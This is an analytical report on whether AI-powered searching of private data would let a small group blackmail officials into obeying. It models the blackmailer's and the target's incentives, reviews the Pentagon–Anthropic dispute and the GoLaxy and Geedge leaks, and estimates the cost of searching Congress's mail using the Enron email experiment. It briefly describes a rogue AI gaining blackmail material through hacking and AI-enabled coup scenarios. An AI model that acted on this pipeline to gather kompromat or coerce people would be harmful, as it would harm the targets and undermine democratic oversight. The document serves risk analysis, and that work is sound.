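# Whether AI-scaled discovery of secrets would expand political coercion

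## The argument, the objections and the steps from secret to obedience

Blackmail is a demand backed by a threat to reveal compromising material, which is true information that a person would give something up to keep hidden. This material is often called by the Russian word kompromat. Most blackmailers want money, but when the target holds public office, they may instead want the official to vote, rule, appoint, investigate or stay silent as they wish. Using threats to get this is political coercion, and blackmail is one form of it. Someone who could harm an official may have leverage, the ability to change the official's conduct because of that possible harm, even without voicing a threat.

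Finding compromising material used to be slow work for detectives, spies and disloyal friends. AI systems can now search many people's messages, photographs and recordings for it at a low cost per person, a practice called AI-scaled discovery here. Some writers fear that this would let a small group gain a hold over much of a government. Sceptics reply that finding the secret was never the hard part. The fear rests on five premises:

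1. Officials, like everyone else, leave a great deal of private data on their phones, in their mailboxes and on the servers of companies.
2. Until recently a person had to read or listen to that data to find a secret in it, and such labour was scarce.
3. AI systems can do the reading, so labour no longer limits how many people one group can search.
4. A small group that obtained the data could therefore hold compromising material on many officials at once.
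5. With that material, the group could steer the institutions in which those officials serve.

The security technologist Bruce Schneier (2023), in *The Internet Enabled Mass Surveillance. AI Will Enable Mass Spying*, made the case for the first three. In his example, a private detective hired for surveillance reports where someone went, whom they met and what they bought, while one hired to spy reports what they said. Computers made surveillance cheap decades ago, but spying still needed a human listener. Even a government that breaks into a phone with commercial spyware must have someone sort through the conversations. Schneier argued that AI removes this limit, because it can summarise an hour-long meeting in a page, sort millions of conversations by topic and identify whom people tell secrets to. He conceded that some of the tools were primitive, but they have improved enormously since,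 and an experiment on 150 mailboxes from the failed energy company Enron has estimated the cost of the reading. Schneier worried about conformity, social control and advertising, and did not mention blackmail.

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) briefly mention blackmail in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, where they consider how a rogue AI, meaning one that pursues its own goals outside human control, might get people to act for it. They write that hacking could give it "blackmail material or funds" for influencing people. They add that where power is concentrated, influencing the leaders is enough, because they can direct everyone below them. That would make premise 5 easier to satisfy, since a group would need a few well-placed officials rather than hundreds. They also caution that some people resist persuasion, so every approach to a person risks leaking part of the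 plan. They think an AI could reduce that risk by building trust first, by nudging people towards one of the options they were already weighing, or by borrowing the methods of spies and criminals.

The fullest account of how a small group might use AI to take over a state is *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), written for the research organisation Forethought by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar. One of its scenarios comes close to this report's subject, though the main text never uses the word "blackmail". In that scenario, a head of state with sole access to very capable AI surveils the population and brings selective lawsuits against opponents, among other measures, until nobody can stop the dissolution of the legislature. Governments lack the staff to make full use of many of their legal powers, and cheap AI labour would let a leader use them all against chosen enemies.

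This omission makes sense because the three authors mainly worry that a leader could replace officials with loyal AI systems, and would then have less need to frighten them. Selective enforcement also differs from blackmail because a prosecutor needs an offence, which may not be secret, and loses nothing by bringing the case. So the literature supports the first three premises in some detail but contains only about a sentence of argument for the step from holding secrets to steering institutions.

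### The puzzle of the missing blackmail

Katja Grace, an AI researcher who writes the blog *World Spirit Sock Puppet*, has asked why she sees so little blackmail. Plenty of people have done things they would hate to see published in detail, evidence is probably not very hard to get, and quite a few people are amoral. A blackmailer who wants to embarrass someone properly has to tell the public, so ordinary people ought to hear about some of the cases. Grace is not sure she remembers ever hearing of one.

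Her observation casts serious doubt on premise 5. Former partners, assistants, accountants and drivers already know secrets about powerful people, without having had to search for them. If few of them use that knowledge to extract votes and rulings, then making secrets easier to discover may not matter much. One reply is that an insider usually knows one person's secrets, has some affection for or fear of that person, and is the first suspect if a threat arrives, while a group holding material on two hundred strangers has none of these handicaps. The reply has to rest on those differences, because easier discovery alone does not answer the objection.

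Grace offers two explanations. The first is that blackmailers reveal their own wrongdoing to the person with the most reason to resent it. She compares this to stealing something from right in front of someone. The victim may respond destructively, by telling everyone. An official could report the threat to the police, colleagues or the press instead of obeying it. A group that threatens many officials gives each of them that choice, and one report may be enough to expose the rest of the scheme.

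Her second explanation, by contrast, is that blackmail may be common but mostly stay private because blackmailers usually set a price that victims will pay. People would then be underestimating their own risk. One reply to Grace's post reports a case that must have worked for years in complete privacy. The same reply mentions a rich friend who has spent years revealing potentially damaging things about themselves, with no bad consequences. The two anecdotes support opposite conclusions, and neither shows how often blackmail happens.

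The theory of invisible success works best if targets badly overestimate the danger of refusing. Suppose blackmailers make 1,000 demands and 900 targets give in. If the blackmailers publish against half of the 100 who refuse, 50 secrets come out, and a curious observer would hear of some. If they publish against only one refuser in twenty, five secrets come out and the trade is nearly invisible. But refusing is then quite safe, and it becomes hard to see why 900 people gave in. They may have overestimated the danger because they were frightened and could hardly ask around. The theory also gets some support from another of Grace's readers, who pointed out that a secret released after a failed threat may look like a scandal of unknown origin rather than blackmail.

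The silence is therefore poor evidence about how often blackmail succeeds, but somewhat better evidence that blackmailers seldom carry out their threats in a way that anyone recognises.

### Why carrying out the threat often does not pay

The same reader worked through the blackmailer's choice of whether to publish. If the victim pays, publishing gains nothing and invites prosecution. Publishing after a refusal carries the same legal risk, doesn't bring in the money, and uses up the blackmailer's only hold over the victim. The reader could think of only two situations in which publishing made sense: the blackmailer expects to threaten the same victim again, or has several victims who know about one another, so that ruining one makes the others believe the threat.

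Shavell and Spier (2002) had already modeled the problem formally in *Threats Without Binding Commitment*. Their threatener cannot commit himself to act if the victim refuses or to hold back if the victim pays. The threat can be carried out only once, just as a secret can be revealed only once. If carrying it out would leave the threatener worse off, he extracts nothing, because the victim can see that he would rather not act.

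Suppose instead that the blackmailer would gain by carrying out his threat, perhaps because a newspaper would buy the story or a rival would fall. He will then publish if the victim refuses to pay. But if the game has a known end, he will also publish after taking the payment in the last round. The victim foresees this and does not pay in the last round, which removes the reason to pay in the round before, and so on back to the start. Shavell and Spier find that an equilibrium in which the victim keeps paying exists only if the game has no fixed end. In that equilibrium, the blackmailer holds back because he expects further payments.

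A simple version of the open-ended game shows how much a blackmailer can demand. Let *b* be the blackmailer's gain from publishing, *p* the blackmailer's gain from each round of obedience, and *d* the weight, below 1, that both sides put on the next round relative to this one. For simplicity, the target also loses *p* by obeying each round. A blackmailer who has just received *p* can publish and gain *b*, or wait and collect *p* in every later round, which is worth *dp*/(1 − *d*). The blackmailer will wait if that sum is at least *b*. The target will go on obeying as long as the total loss from obedience, *p*/(1 − *d*), is no greater than the loss from exposure. With *d* = 0.9, *b* = 20 and a loss from exposure of 100, the arrangement lasts for any *p* between about 2.2 and 10. The target refuses if the demand is higher, and the blackmailer does better to publish if it is lower.

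Under the model, a one-off demand, such as for a single decisive vote, will fail. An official close to retirement is also a poor target because the last round is foreseeable. A blackmailer does better with someone who will be useful for years and expects to be.

Research on coercion between states has reached a related result. In *The Art of Coercion*, the political scientist Reid Pauly reports that strong states get their way by coercion only about a third of the time. He argues that this is because targets often expect punishment whether or not they comply, and illustrates the point with efforts to stop nuclear programmes in South Africa, Iraq, Libya and Iran. In what he calls the assurance dilemma, making a threat more credible makes the promise not to punish those who comply less credible. Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro, in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, likewise hold that a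 coercer needs both a credible threat and a credible promise, and that the promise's credibility depends on the coercer's power and reputation for restraint. A secret police force may have such a reputation with the people it controls, but an anonymous group that has just stolen someone's mail does not.

### Six steps

Between the private data and the obedient official lie six steps, and a scheme can fail at any of them.

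1. Access is possession of the private data, as distinct from the ability to search it. Premise 1 is true of nearly every official and gives nobody access.
2. Discovery is the search for something in the data that the official would want hidden. This is the step that AI has made cheap.
3. Verification means establishing that the find is true and that other people would believe it. Language models make mistakes, and a target who receives a threat based on a misread joke knows at once that the blackmailer has nothing.
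4. The threat has to reach the target and be credible. A credible threat is one that the target believes the blackmailer will carry out after refusal and withhold after compliance.
5. Handling is the continuing work of contacting, pressing, reassuring and checking on a person under threat. Somebody must notice when the official votes the wrong way, and decide whether it was defiance or a misunderstanding.
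6. Lasting compliance means that the official goes on obeying, through new demands and changes of circumstance, for as long as the blackmailer needs.

Suppose that a group sets out to control 1,000 officials and that half of those remaining drop out at each of six steps. About 16 are left at the end. If discovery becomes perfect and the other five steps stay the same, about 31 are left. Whether 31 officials matter depends on who they are. One judge can decide a case on an evenly split court, and three members can decide a vote in a closely divided chamber, but 31 scattered backbenchers might achieve very little.

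AI might also help with the steps after a secret is found. It can compare the secret with other records, draft a threat in a suitable tone and monitor voting records continuously. But evidence that AI can search cheaply does not show whether it can keep a frightened and resentful person obedient for years.

### The target's decision

The fourth and sixth steps turn on what the target decides. Let *L* be the loss that the target would suffer from exposure and *C* the cost of obeying. Let *q*₁ be the chance of exposure after refusal and *q*₂ the chance of exposure after obeying, both as the target sees them. A target who refuses expects to lose *q*₁*L*. A target who obeys expects to lose *C* + *q*₂*L*. Obeying is the cheaper course, and the target yields, when

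*L*(*q*₁ − *q*₂) > *C*.

A blackmailer's leverage depends partly on how damaging the secret is, but also on how much the victim's obedience reduces the chance of exposure. If obeying makes no difference to that chance, even a terrible secret gives the blackmailer no leverage.

Suppose a legislator is hiding an affair and puts the harm from exposure at 100 on their own scale. A blackmailer wants one vote. Casting it would do the legislator 20 units of harm, counting the damage with constituents, the shame and the risk that somebody works out the reason. The legislator thinks exposure has a 50 per cent chance after refusal and a 20 per cent chance after obedience. Obeying therefore reduces the expected harm from exposure by 100 × 0.3 = 30, which is more than 20, so the legislator yields, though small changes in these numbers can reverse the decision.

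| Situation | *L* | *q*₁ | *q*₂ | *L*(*q*₁ − *q*₂) | *C* | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The starting case | 100 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 30 | 20 | Yields |
| The legislator doubts the threat | 100 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 10 | 20 | Refuses |
| The legislator doubts the promise | 100 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 10 | 20 | Refuses |
| The blackmailer wants a costlier vote | 100 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 30 | 40 | Refuses |
| A ruthless blackmailer whom nobody trusts | 100 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 10 | 20 | Refuses |

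The last row gives a numerical example of Pauly's assurance dilemma. The blackmailer has made the threat much more frightening than in the starting case, and as a result the target no longer complies.

The rule gives the target only two options and leaves out reporting the threat, which has its own risks and benefits. It also counts only one act in *C*, although a sensible target will expect further demands and include those too. Obedience can also raise *L*. A legislator who trades a vote to keep an affair secret must then hide the trade as well, which may be the more damaging secret. This helps the blackmailer and is a reason to start with a small request.

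### What cheaper discovery changes

None of the four quantities includes the cost of finding the secret. Suppose two blackmailers hold the same photograph of the same legislator, but one paid a detective $50,000 for it and the other paid an AI company $5. The legislator would lose as much from publication in either case, and as much from casting the vote the blackmailer wants. Once the money is spent, the two blackmailers also have the same reasons to publish or hold back. Cheap discovery makes it worthwhile to investigate many more people, but it does not by itself make any of them more likely to obey.

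It can do so indirectly. A detective on a budget stops at the first usable secret, while a system that reads twenty years of mail can look for the worst one, and a worse secret raises *L*. In the table's second row, the legislator doubts the threat and refuses. If the same search had turned up a crime worth 250 to hide, the left side would be 250 × 0.1 = 25, and the legislator would yield despite doubting the threat.

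Having many targets can raise *q*₁. A blackmailer with one victim gains nothing from publishing after a refusal, but one with two hundred may keep the others obedient by ruining the first to refuse, so each victim has more reason to take the threat seriously. This is the exception that Grace's reader allowed, and it is probably the best argument that scale changes the nature of blackmail as well as its amount. However, the other victims must learn that the official was ruined for refusing, and not in an unrelated scandal. The blackmailer therefore has to reveal to many people that the scheme exists, and any of them could report it.

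Scale also lets a group select whom to coerce. Suppose one official in fifty has a bad enough secret and a timid enough temperament to satisfy the rule. A group that can investigate only ten officials will probably find none who do, while a group that can search a thousand should find about twenty. The larger search finds more people for whom the inequality already held, without changing anyone's *L* or *C*. Their private messages may also help the group guess who they are.

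Better prediction can also help the person being threatened. *Factors of extortion scenarios*, an essay on threats involving advanced AI, finds it unclear whether improved prediction favours the threatener or the threatened. The essay reports an argument that being predictable can be an advantage, because a commitment works best when the other side can see that it is real. For example, a blackmailer who learns from an official's mail that the official is firmly resolved never to give in has little reason to make the threat.

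Easier discovery could also weaken the blackmailer's hold. Blackmail depends on exclusivity, meaning that few people besides the blackmailer can reveal the secret. If several groups can obtain and search the same data, obeying one of them gives no protection from the rest. Let *r* be the chance that somebody else exposes the secret whatever the target does. If that risk is independent of the blackmailer's conduct, the gap between *q*₁ and *q*₂ shrinks to 1 − *r* times its former size. In the starting case, the left side falls from 30 to 30(1 − *r*), and the legislator stops yielding once *r* reaches one third. Frequent scandals might also lower *L* if voters grow used to them. A group that expects a secret to leak anyway may prefer to publish it at a time of its choosing.

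Officials may also obey without being threatened or handled. Schneier argues that people who know they are under constant surveillance conform and censor themselves. An official may do the same for fear of what a powerful body might know. This anticipatory compliance involves no blackmailer who can be reported, and it can happen even if nobody has read the official's mail. The decision rule still applies, with the official's guesses in place of a spoken threat, and it suggests how far the effect would go. Suppose an official with 100 to lose thinks that annoying the security service would raise the chance of exposure by three percentage points. The added expected loss, on the left side of the rule, is 3. That is enough to make the official drop a hostile question in committee if they would lose 2 by dropping it, but far too little to change their vote if they would lose 20 by changing it.

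## Who could search officials' private data, from the Pentagon dispute to the GoLaxy files

Anyone who wants to search officials' private data must first obtain it, and AI has helped much less with obtaining data than with searching it. The most likely holders of private data on many officials at once are their own government, foreign intelligence services and the companies whose services officials use every day.

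### The Pentagon and Anthropic

US defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, since 2024. In July 2025 the Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms allowed military users to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations with Claude, but ruled out lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

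That autumn the department told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept a clause permitting "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) recounts that on 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would shut it out of work with every federal agency and designate it a supply chain risk, a label Congress created for suppliers through whom an adversary might sabotage military systems. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions. Hegseth called the company's worries "understandable" but said that other vendors had never raised them and would never hold a veto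 over the department.

Amodei refused publicly two days later. His *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026) pointed out that the government can already buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. Each record may be harmless alone, but AI can combine them into a full picture of anyone's life. The dispute may have involved this kind of data. *The age of spying* (Yank-Jacobs, 2026) cites a report in The Atlantic that the Pentagon wanted Claude to analyse data that could include Americans' GPS-tracked movements, card payments and Google searches.

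Amodei had made a broader argument in an essay a few weeks earlier, which Yank-Jacobs also quotes. A government that recorded far more than it does today would once have had trouble sorting through it all, but with AI "it could all be transcribed, interpreted, and triangulated". This goes a step beyond Schneier's point that AI can do the listening. Recordings that nobody will play are worth almost nothing, so an agency has little reason to pay for them or fight for them in court. By making such recordings useful, AI gives governments a reason to seek more access, although it does not give them the access itself.

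Purchased records could be enough to compromise an official. Location data that places a phone at the same address across town every Thursday night may reveal an affair without anyone reading a message. A ban on mass surveillance might not prevent this kind of search, because a lawyer could argue that looking up the 535 voting members of Congress by name is not mass surveillance.

On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced the designation. Hegseth eventually designated the company under two laws, and Anthropic challenged both designations. In August Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, struck down one designation and blocked the government-wide ban, finding that the administration had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its views. The appeals court in Washington then upheld the other designation by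 two votes to one, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The majority thought the designation reasonable and rejected the claim of retaliation. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, wrote on 20 November that the court probably would.

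These cases concern how the government may treat a supplier that refuses its requests. They do not settle whether the government may use AI to analyse the records it buys about Americans, and the dispute did not reveal any programme for searching officials' data.

Anthropic's refusal probably did little to limit the government's ability to search. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that the restrictions on military users were purely contractual. Anthropic could not enforce them technically and could not see what the department typed into Claude. The department also had other suppliers. Records obtained for *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) cover its dealings with OpenAI, Google and xAI as well as Anthropic. *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher* (Constantin, 2026) reported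 that 90 per cent of the Pentagon's classified AI workload had moved away from Anthropic by September. A government that already has the data can change suppliers in months, so the law, and government staff's willingness to break it, are likely to matter more than any one company's terms of service.

### The GoLaxy files

In April 2025 a colleague sent Brett Goldstein, a former government technologist at Vanderbilt University, a link to 399 pages of Chinese documents, some with photographs of prominent Americans. A disgruntled employee had apparently leaked the documents from GoLaxy, a Beijing company founded by the state-run Chinese Academy of Sciences. Goldstein and the political scientist Brett Benson studied them, and The New York Times' *China Turns to A.I. in Information Warfare* (2025) reported on them that August.

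GoLaxy claimed in one document to have built profiles of 117 current and former members of Congress. All those listed were Republicans, though the newspaper thought the company had probably collected data on Democrats too. The company also tracked more than 2,000 American political and public figures and 4,000 right-wing influencers and supporters of President Trump, along with journalists, scholars and entrepreneurs.

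Most of the data behind these numbers seems to have been public. GoLaxy collected 1.8 million articles a day from the Chinese app WeChat, and the documents also mention four million posts from X and 10,000 from Facebook. GoLaxy told the New York Times that its products relied mainly on open-source data and that it did not specially collect data on US officials. It also called the newspaper's information about the company "misinformation". The documents do not show how detailed the politicians' profiles were or what GoLaxy did with them.

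GoLaxy's work elsewhere suggests it wanted to persuade people. The Record's *The GoLaxy papers* describes how the company scraped social media, built psychological profiles and used AI to run fake online personas suited to each target. In Hong Kong, it identified some 180,000 Twitter accounts and spread messages playing down opposition to the 2020 national security law. Before Taiwan's 2024 election, it recommended messages to exploit divisions among voters. Former US officials told the New York Times they had seen no evidence of GoLaxy influence operations in the United States.

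The files therefore show no coercion. Nobody has produced evidence that GoLaxy threatened a member of Congress or held a secret about one. The case shows that a company with close links to a foreign state thought it worthwhile to keep files on more than a hundred legislators. Defense One (2025) noted that direct government control had not been publicly confirmed, though current and former American officials had little doubt that the Communist Party ultimately controlled the firm. Most of the dated documents were from 2020, 2022 and 2023, so they are weak evidence of what GoLaxy could do with today's models.

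Public posts could sometimes still lead to compromising material. An AI system might link an official to an anonymous account through its writing style, or find an old post that the official has since deleted. But politicians mostly post what they want people to see, and if an embarrassing post is public, a blackmailer isn't the only one who can find it.

Other Chinese collections are more worrying. The Record mentions the 2015 breach of the Office of Personnel Management, the US government's personnel agency, and the later hack of Starwood hotels. American officials long thought that China was storing such data for later use, and Benson thinks that AI has now made it usable. Hotel bookings can place two people in the same building on the same night. But neither The Record nor the Times reports that GoLaxy had any of the stolen records.

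A second leak exposed Geedge Networks, a company with much deeper access to private data. Benson and Goldstein (2026) studied the leaked documents in *China's Surveillance Moves Overseas*. Geedge sells a commercial version of the system that China uses to censor and monitor the internet. Its equipment combines each citizen's internet traffic, locations and social connections into a single profile. The company's researchers explored using language models to interpret intercepted data and predict who might become a threat. Geedge has exported its systems to Myanmar, Pakistan, Ethiopia and Kazakhstan.

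A government that monitors its whole population's internet traffic also monitors its legislators and judges, without having to hack any of them. The governments in these countries may already have access to at least their own officials' browsing histories and locations. Benson and Goldstein point out that the Chinese supplier could also have a hidden way into the data, though the Geedge documents do not show that this is happening.

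### What officials tell chatbots

Chatbot companies hold another kind of record: their users' conversations. Axios' *What happens to the secrets you share with AI* reported in August 2026 that people ask chatbots about their health, money, work and relationships. Scientific American's 2023 opinion piece *Chatbot Honeypot* quoted a user who had told an AI companion "things from my past that no one else on this planet knows about". The piece warned that foreign spies might target such conversations to compromise people with access to state secrets.

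A chat log may contain something an official has told nobody else, whereas an email contains only what they were willing to tell at least one other person. Such a secret ought to be valuable to a blackmailer because almost nobody else has it, but that also narrows the range of suspects. If an official has confessed something only to one chatbot, any threat to reveal it must come from the company, one of its employees or someone who broke in. The company would be risking its whole business for one official's vote. A rogue employee or a hacker has less to lose and might be harder to identify.

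In the United States, the rules on giving chat logs to the government are stricter than those on a company's own use of them. The digital-rights group EFF argues that police need a warrant to compel a company to hand over chat logs, just as they do for email. The warrant must rest on probable cause and specify what the police are looking for. This is an advocate's reading of the Constitution, but OpenAI explicitly accepts the requirement. EFF thinks Anthropic could be clearer about it.

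The harder cases involve "reverse" warrants, which start with a piece of information and require a company to find the people it fits. Police have used them to identify everyone who typed a certain phrase into a search engine. A similar order could require an AI company to find every user who asked how to hide money from a spouse, and some of them might be officials. Courts are beginning to rule such broad demands unconstitutional, according to EFF.

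A warrant requirement limits the police, but doesn't prevent a company from reading what it stores. Axios found that few rules directly govern how AI companies use what people tell their chatbots, so users rely largely on the companies' own promises. Meta says it may use conversations with its AI to personalise advertising, except those on certain sensitive subjects, including health, politics and religion. Apple handles requests on the user's device where it can, and says it cannot read those it sends to its servers. Threatening to reveal a conversation unless an official changes a vote would be a crime, but a company that searched its logs for officials' secrets without making a threat might violate only its own privacy policy.

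The risk also depends on how an official uses a chatbot. Anthropic cannot see what military users type into the version of Claude that runs on the Pentagon's systems. Conversations at home are probably more dangerous, because a legislator who uses a personal account may leave a record on a company's servers.

### The ability to search spreads faster than access

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own computers, trail the best public models by months. If the best public model can search a stolen mailbox well today, the thief will soon be able to do the same with a model that no company can monitor or switch off. Restrictions on the use of commercial models can therefore delay such a search only briefly.

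Downloading a better model doesn't give anyone access to a senator's messages. Those stay with the senator, the people who received them, the companies that store them, and any government or hacker that has broken in. If thieves sell a stolen archive or put it online, many groups can search it, and none of them has exclusive access.

Chip shortages that slow a national surveillance system may not slow a blackmailer. Benson and Goldstein found that Geedge's researchers complained of "GPU limitations" in 2024, when American export controls restricted China's supply of advanced chips, and turned to simpler methods. But Geedge wanted to model the behaviour of whole populations. A group interested in a few thousand officials would need a tiny fraction of the chips.

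The second complication is that AI companies have stronger models than the public does. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) argue that the most advanced systems will first be used inside the companies that develop them, and that some may never be released. They fear this could let a company accumulate power undetected and eventually disrupt democratic institutions. They focus on AI that speeds up AI research, and their main argument does not involve blackmail.

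An unreleased model may have little advantage in discovering secrets once it has the data, since a weaker model can also notice that an email is about an affair. A stronger model might do better with faint clues scattered over thousands of records. Its advantage might matter more for getting the data. Bengio and colleagues mentioned hacking as a way for an AI to get blackmail material, and a model that can break into well-defended systems gives its user access to the data inside them. A laboratory that had such a model and also stored millions of private conversations would have two advantages, and few other groups have even one.

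### Obedience without a threat

Access can also bring influence through anticipatory compliance, when officials hold back because they fear what a powerful body might know. This answers the objection that blackmail is hard to carry out, since nobody has to make a threat believable or manage a frightened target.

In *AI Surveillance and Social Progress*, a July 2026 essay on Schneier on Security, Schneier and the legal scholar Jon Penney argue that AI could strengthen this effect through surveillance, personalisation, uncertainty and authority, each of which adds to the others. A system that can identify you by name and answer questions about your private life is more frightening than a general notice that cameras are in use. The essay offers no measurements of the effect, but researchers made some after Edward Snowden revealed in June 2013 how widely the US National Security Agency monitored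 the internet.

Penney's 2016 study, *Chilling Effects: Online Surveillance and Wikipedia Use*, compared views of 48 Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects before and after the revelations. Views fell by about a fifth, and Penney also found a change in the longer-term trend. *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior*, by Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker, tracked the volume of Google searches in eleven countries for 282 terms that people had rated for sensitivity. Searches for terms that people thought might get them into trouble with the US government fell by a few per cent.

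Both studies measured what people did, which is better than asking them whether they feel watched. But they used totals, so they cannot show who changed their behaviour or why. Some readers may have lost interest in terrorism that summer. People also give up very little by not reading about a car bomb, yet roughly four fifths of the Wikipedia views remained.

Neither study included officials, so neither shows how far a legislator would give in to pressure. Officials have more to lose from exposure than an ordinary reader, and the body that might watch them may also control their budget or next appointment. On the other hand, they have lawyers, staff and allies, and people notice when they change a public position. The measurements fit the earlier calculation that a vague fear is enough to stop a hostile question but not to change an important vote, though they don't test it.

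People may also get used to being watched. Yank-Jacobs cites a 2023 Pew Research Center poll in which 71 per cent of Americans were concerned about how the government used their data, and 61 per cent doubted that anything they did would make a difference. Someone who has given up on privacy may see no point in being careful.

Another weakness of anticipatory compliance, for the watcher, is that officials have to guess what the watcher wants. A frightened official can work out that criticising the security service is unwise, but not which of three amendments the service would like to pass. This fear therefore protects a powerful body from questions, investigations and hostile speeches much better than it steers a legislature. The exception is when everyone already knows what the powerful person wants, for example because a president regularly announces it.

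In August 2025, a newspaper reported that GoLaxy, a company tied to the Chinese state, had profiled three members of Congress, Byron Donalds, Chip Roy and Andy Biggs. As a small test of whether this affected them, a researcher could compare what they and similar colleagues said about China before and after the report. But a profile made from public posts gives a politician little to fear, and some might be proud to be on the list.

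## The Enron experiment on finding secrets in 150 mailboxes

Someone who has obtained officials' private data still has to find something in it that the officials would want hidden. The most direct test of this step comes from computer security. In *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025) used language models to search the email of 150 employees of the failed energy company Enron. The researchers, from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and two universities, wanted to know how AI would change the economics of cybercrime, including blackmail.

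### Many victims or one

Carlini and colleagues argue that attackers have had to choose between sending the same crude attack to millions of people, like the emails from Nigerian princes, and putting great effort into a single rich target, such as a bank. Putting that much effort into attacking each of millions of people would take more human labour than most victims are worth, so ordinary people have seldom had to worry about a skilled attacker targeting them individually.

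Ransomware gangs lock a victim's files and demand money for the key. They choose this threat because it works on many people, since almost everyone wants their files back. But some people have backups, and many would pay more to keep one message private than to recover everything else. Some gangs now also threaten to publish the files, though often this means dumping gigabytes of data that may or may not be sensitive.

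The researchers use a simple formula for what an attack is worth:

value = (profit per victim × number of victims) − cost of preparing the attack.

Suppose a gang spends $200,000 preparing an attack that infects 10,000 computers and earns an average of $50 from each. Its profit is $300,000. Threats tailored to each victim might earn $100 instead, but if a human investigator charges $1,000 to read one victim's files, the gang would lose $900 per victim. If AI can do the reading for $20, the gang would net $80 per victim, and its total profit would rise to $600,000.

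The formula fits a ransomware gang better than a group that coerces legislators for their votes. The gang earns about a hundred times as much from a hundred paying victims as from one, but a group that needs ten votes may gain nothing from controlling nine legislators. The formula also leaves out the risk that one victim's report exposes the whole scheme, which matters far more to the political group than to the gang.

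### What the models found

The researchers first searched the half-million Enron emails for passwords and other short secrets. Conventional software for catching such leaks found slightly more than 300 passwords, and about 70 per cent of its finds were right. A language model found over 600, and more than 95 per cent of its finds were right. The researchers also translated a sample of the emails into other languages. The conventional software found hardly any passwords in Arabic, Bengali or Mandarin, while the language model did about as well as in English, so a foreign intelligence service using one would need fewer linguists.

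An affair is harder to find, because people having one seldom call it that in an email. The researchers sorted the messages by employee and had a model describe the people in each employee's life. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet correctly inferred that one options trader was having an affair with a coworker. It had to combine clues from many emails, in which he discussed groceries and errands with one woman, apparently his wife, and flirted with another and arranged breakfasts and rides to work with her. No other model the researchers tried could reliably find the affair. They estimated the cost of running Claude 3.5 Sonnet over the whole collection at several thousand dollars.

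Searching audio was cheaper. A Google model processed 680 recordings of Enron phone calls and meetings, about 23 hours in all, for up to $15, or about 65 cents per hour of audio. It found three discussions that clearly incriminated the company, including one in which a caller wanted a made-up reason for a shutdown.

The researchers also tested the models on 540 photos that one of them took on a phone in 2024. The models identified members of that researcher's family, worked out where the researcher had travelled and found sensitive medical information on a scanned invoice.

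The results were much worse for a million images picked at random from a public collection of web images. A model flagged 210 as financially sensitive, but the researchers could confirm only 12 when they checked by hand. Most of the rest were harmless, such as stock photos of mock credit cards. The model wrongly flagged only about one image in 5,000, but confirmed finds were much rarer, at about one in 83,000, so there were more than sixteen false alarms for each confirmed find. At about a cent per image, the search cost roughly $10,000, or more than $800 per confirmed find.

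### The cost per person

If "several thousand dollars" means $3,000, the search for affairs and the like cost $20 per employee. At that rate, searching the mailboxes of all 535 voting members of the US Congress would cost $10,700.

However, the Enron mailboxes were tiny by today's standards, with about 3,300 emails per employee. According to Microsoft's *Breaking down the infinite workday*, the average worker now receives 117 emails a day, so 3,300 would arrive in about a month. Ten years of weekdays at that rate would bring about 300,000. The average worker also gets 153 messages each weekday on Teams, Microsoft's chat software.

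Prices have changed as well. AI companies charge by the token, a piece of text that is usually a little shorter than a word. Carlini and colleagues paid $3 per million tokens for a close relative of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. At that price, $3,000 buys a billion tokens, or about 2,000 per email. The table applies the December 2026 prices in Anthropic's *Pricing* to mailboxes of both sizes and leaves out the cost of the models' answers.

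| Model | Price per million tokens read | Enron-sized mailbox | Ten years of modern mail | Ten years of mail for all of Congress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in the 2025 study | $3 | $20 | $1,800 | $960,000 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | $0.50 | $3 | $300 | $160,000 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | $2 | $13 | $1,200 | $640,000 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $4 | $27 | $2,400 | $1.3 million |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 | $53 | $4,800 | $2.6 million |

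The true costs are probably lower than those in the table. Anthropic halves its prices for work that can wait, and 2,000 tokens is a lot for one email. Messages in *The EnronSent Corpus*, UC San Diego's cleaned-up collection of mail that Enron employees sent, average only 144 words, or around 200 tokens. The rest was presumably address lines, quoted replies and duplicates of emails from other employees' files. Removing it might cut the costs by up to nine tenths. Haiku 5.5, the cheapest model listed, is also much newer than Claude 3.5 Sonnet and may well be good enough, though the 2025 study could not test it.

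Searching a whole legislature's mail might therefore cost from about ten thousand dollars to a few million. A few dollars per person is realistic for a small mailbox, but not for ten years of mail read by the best model.

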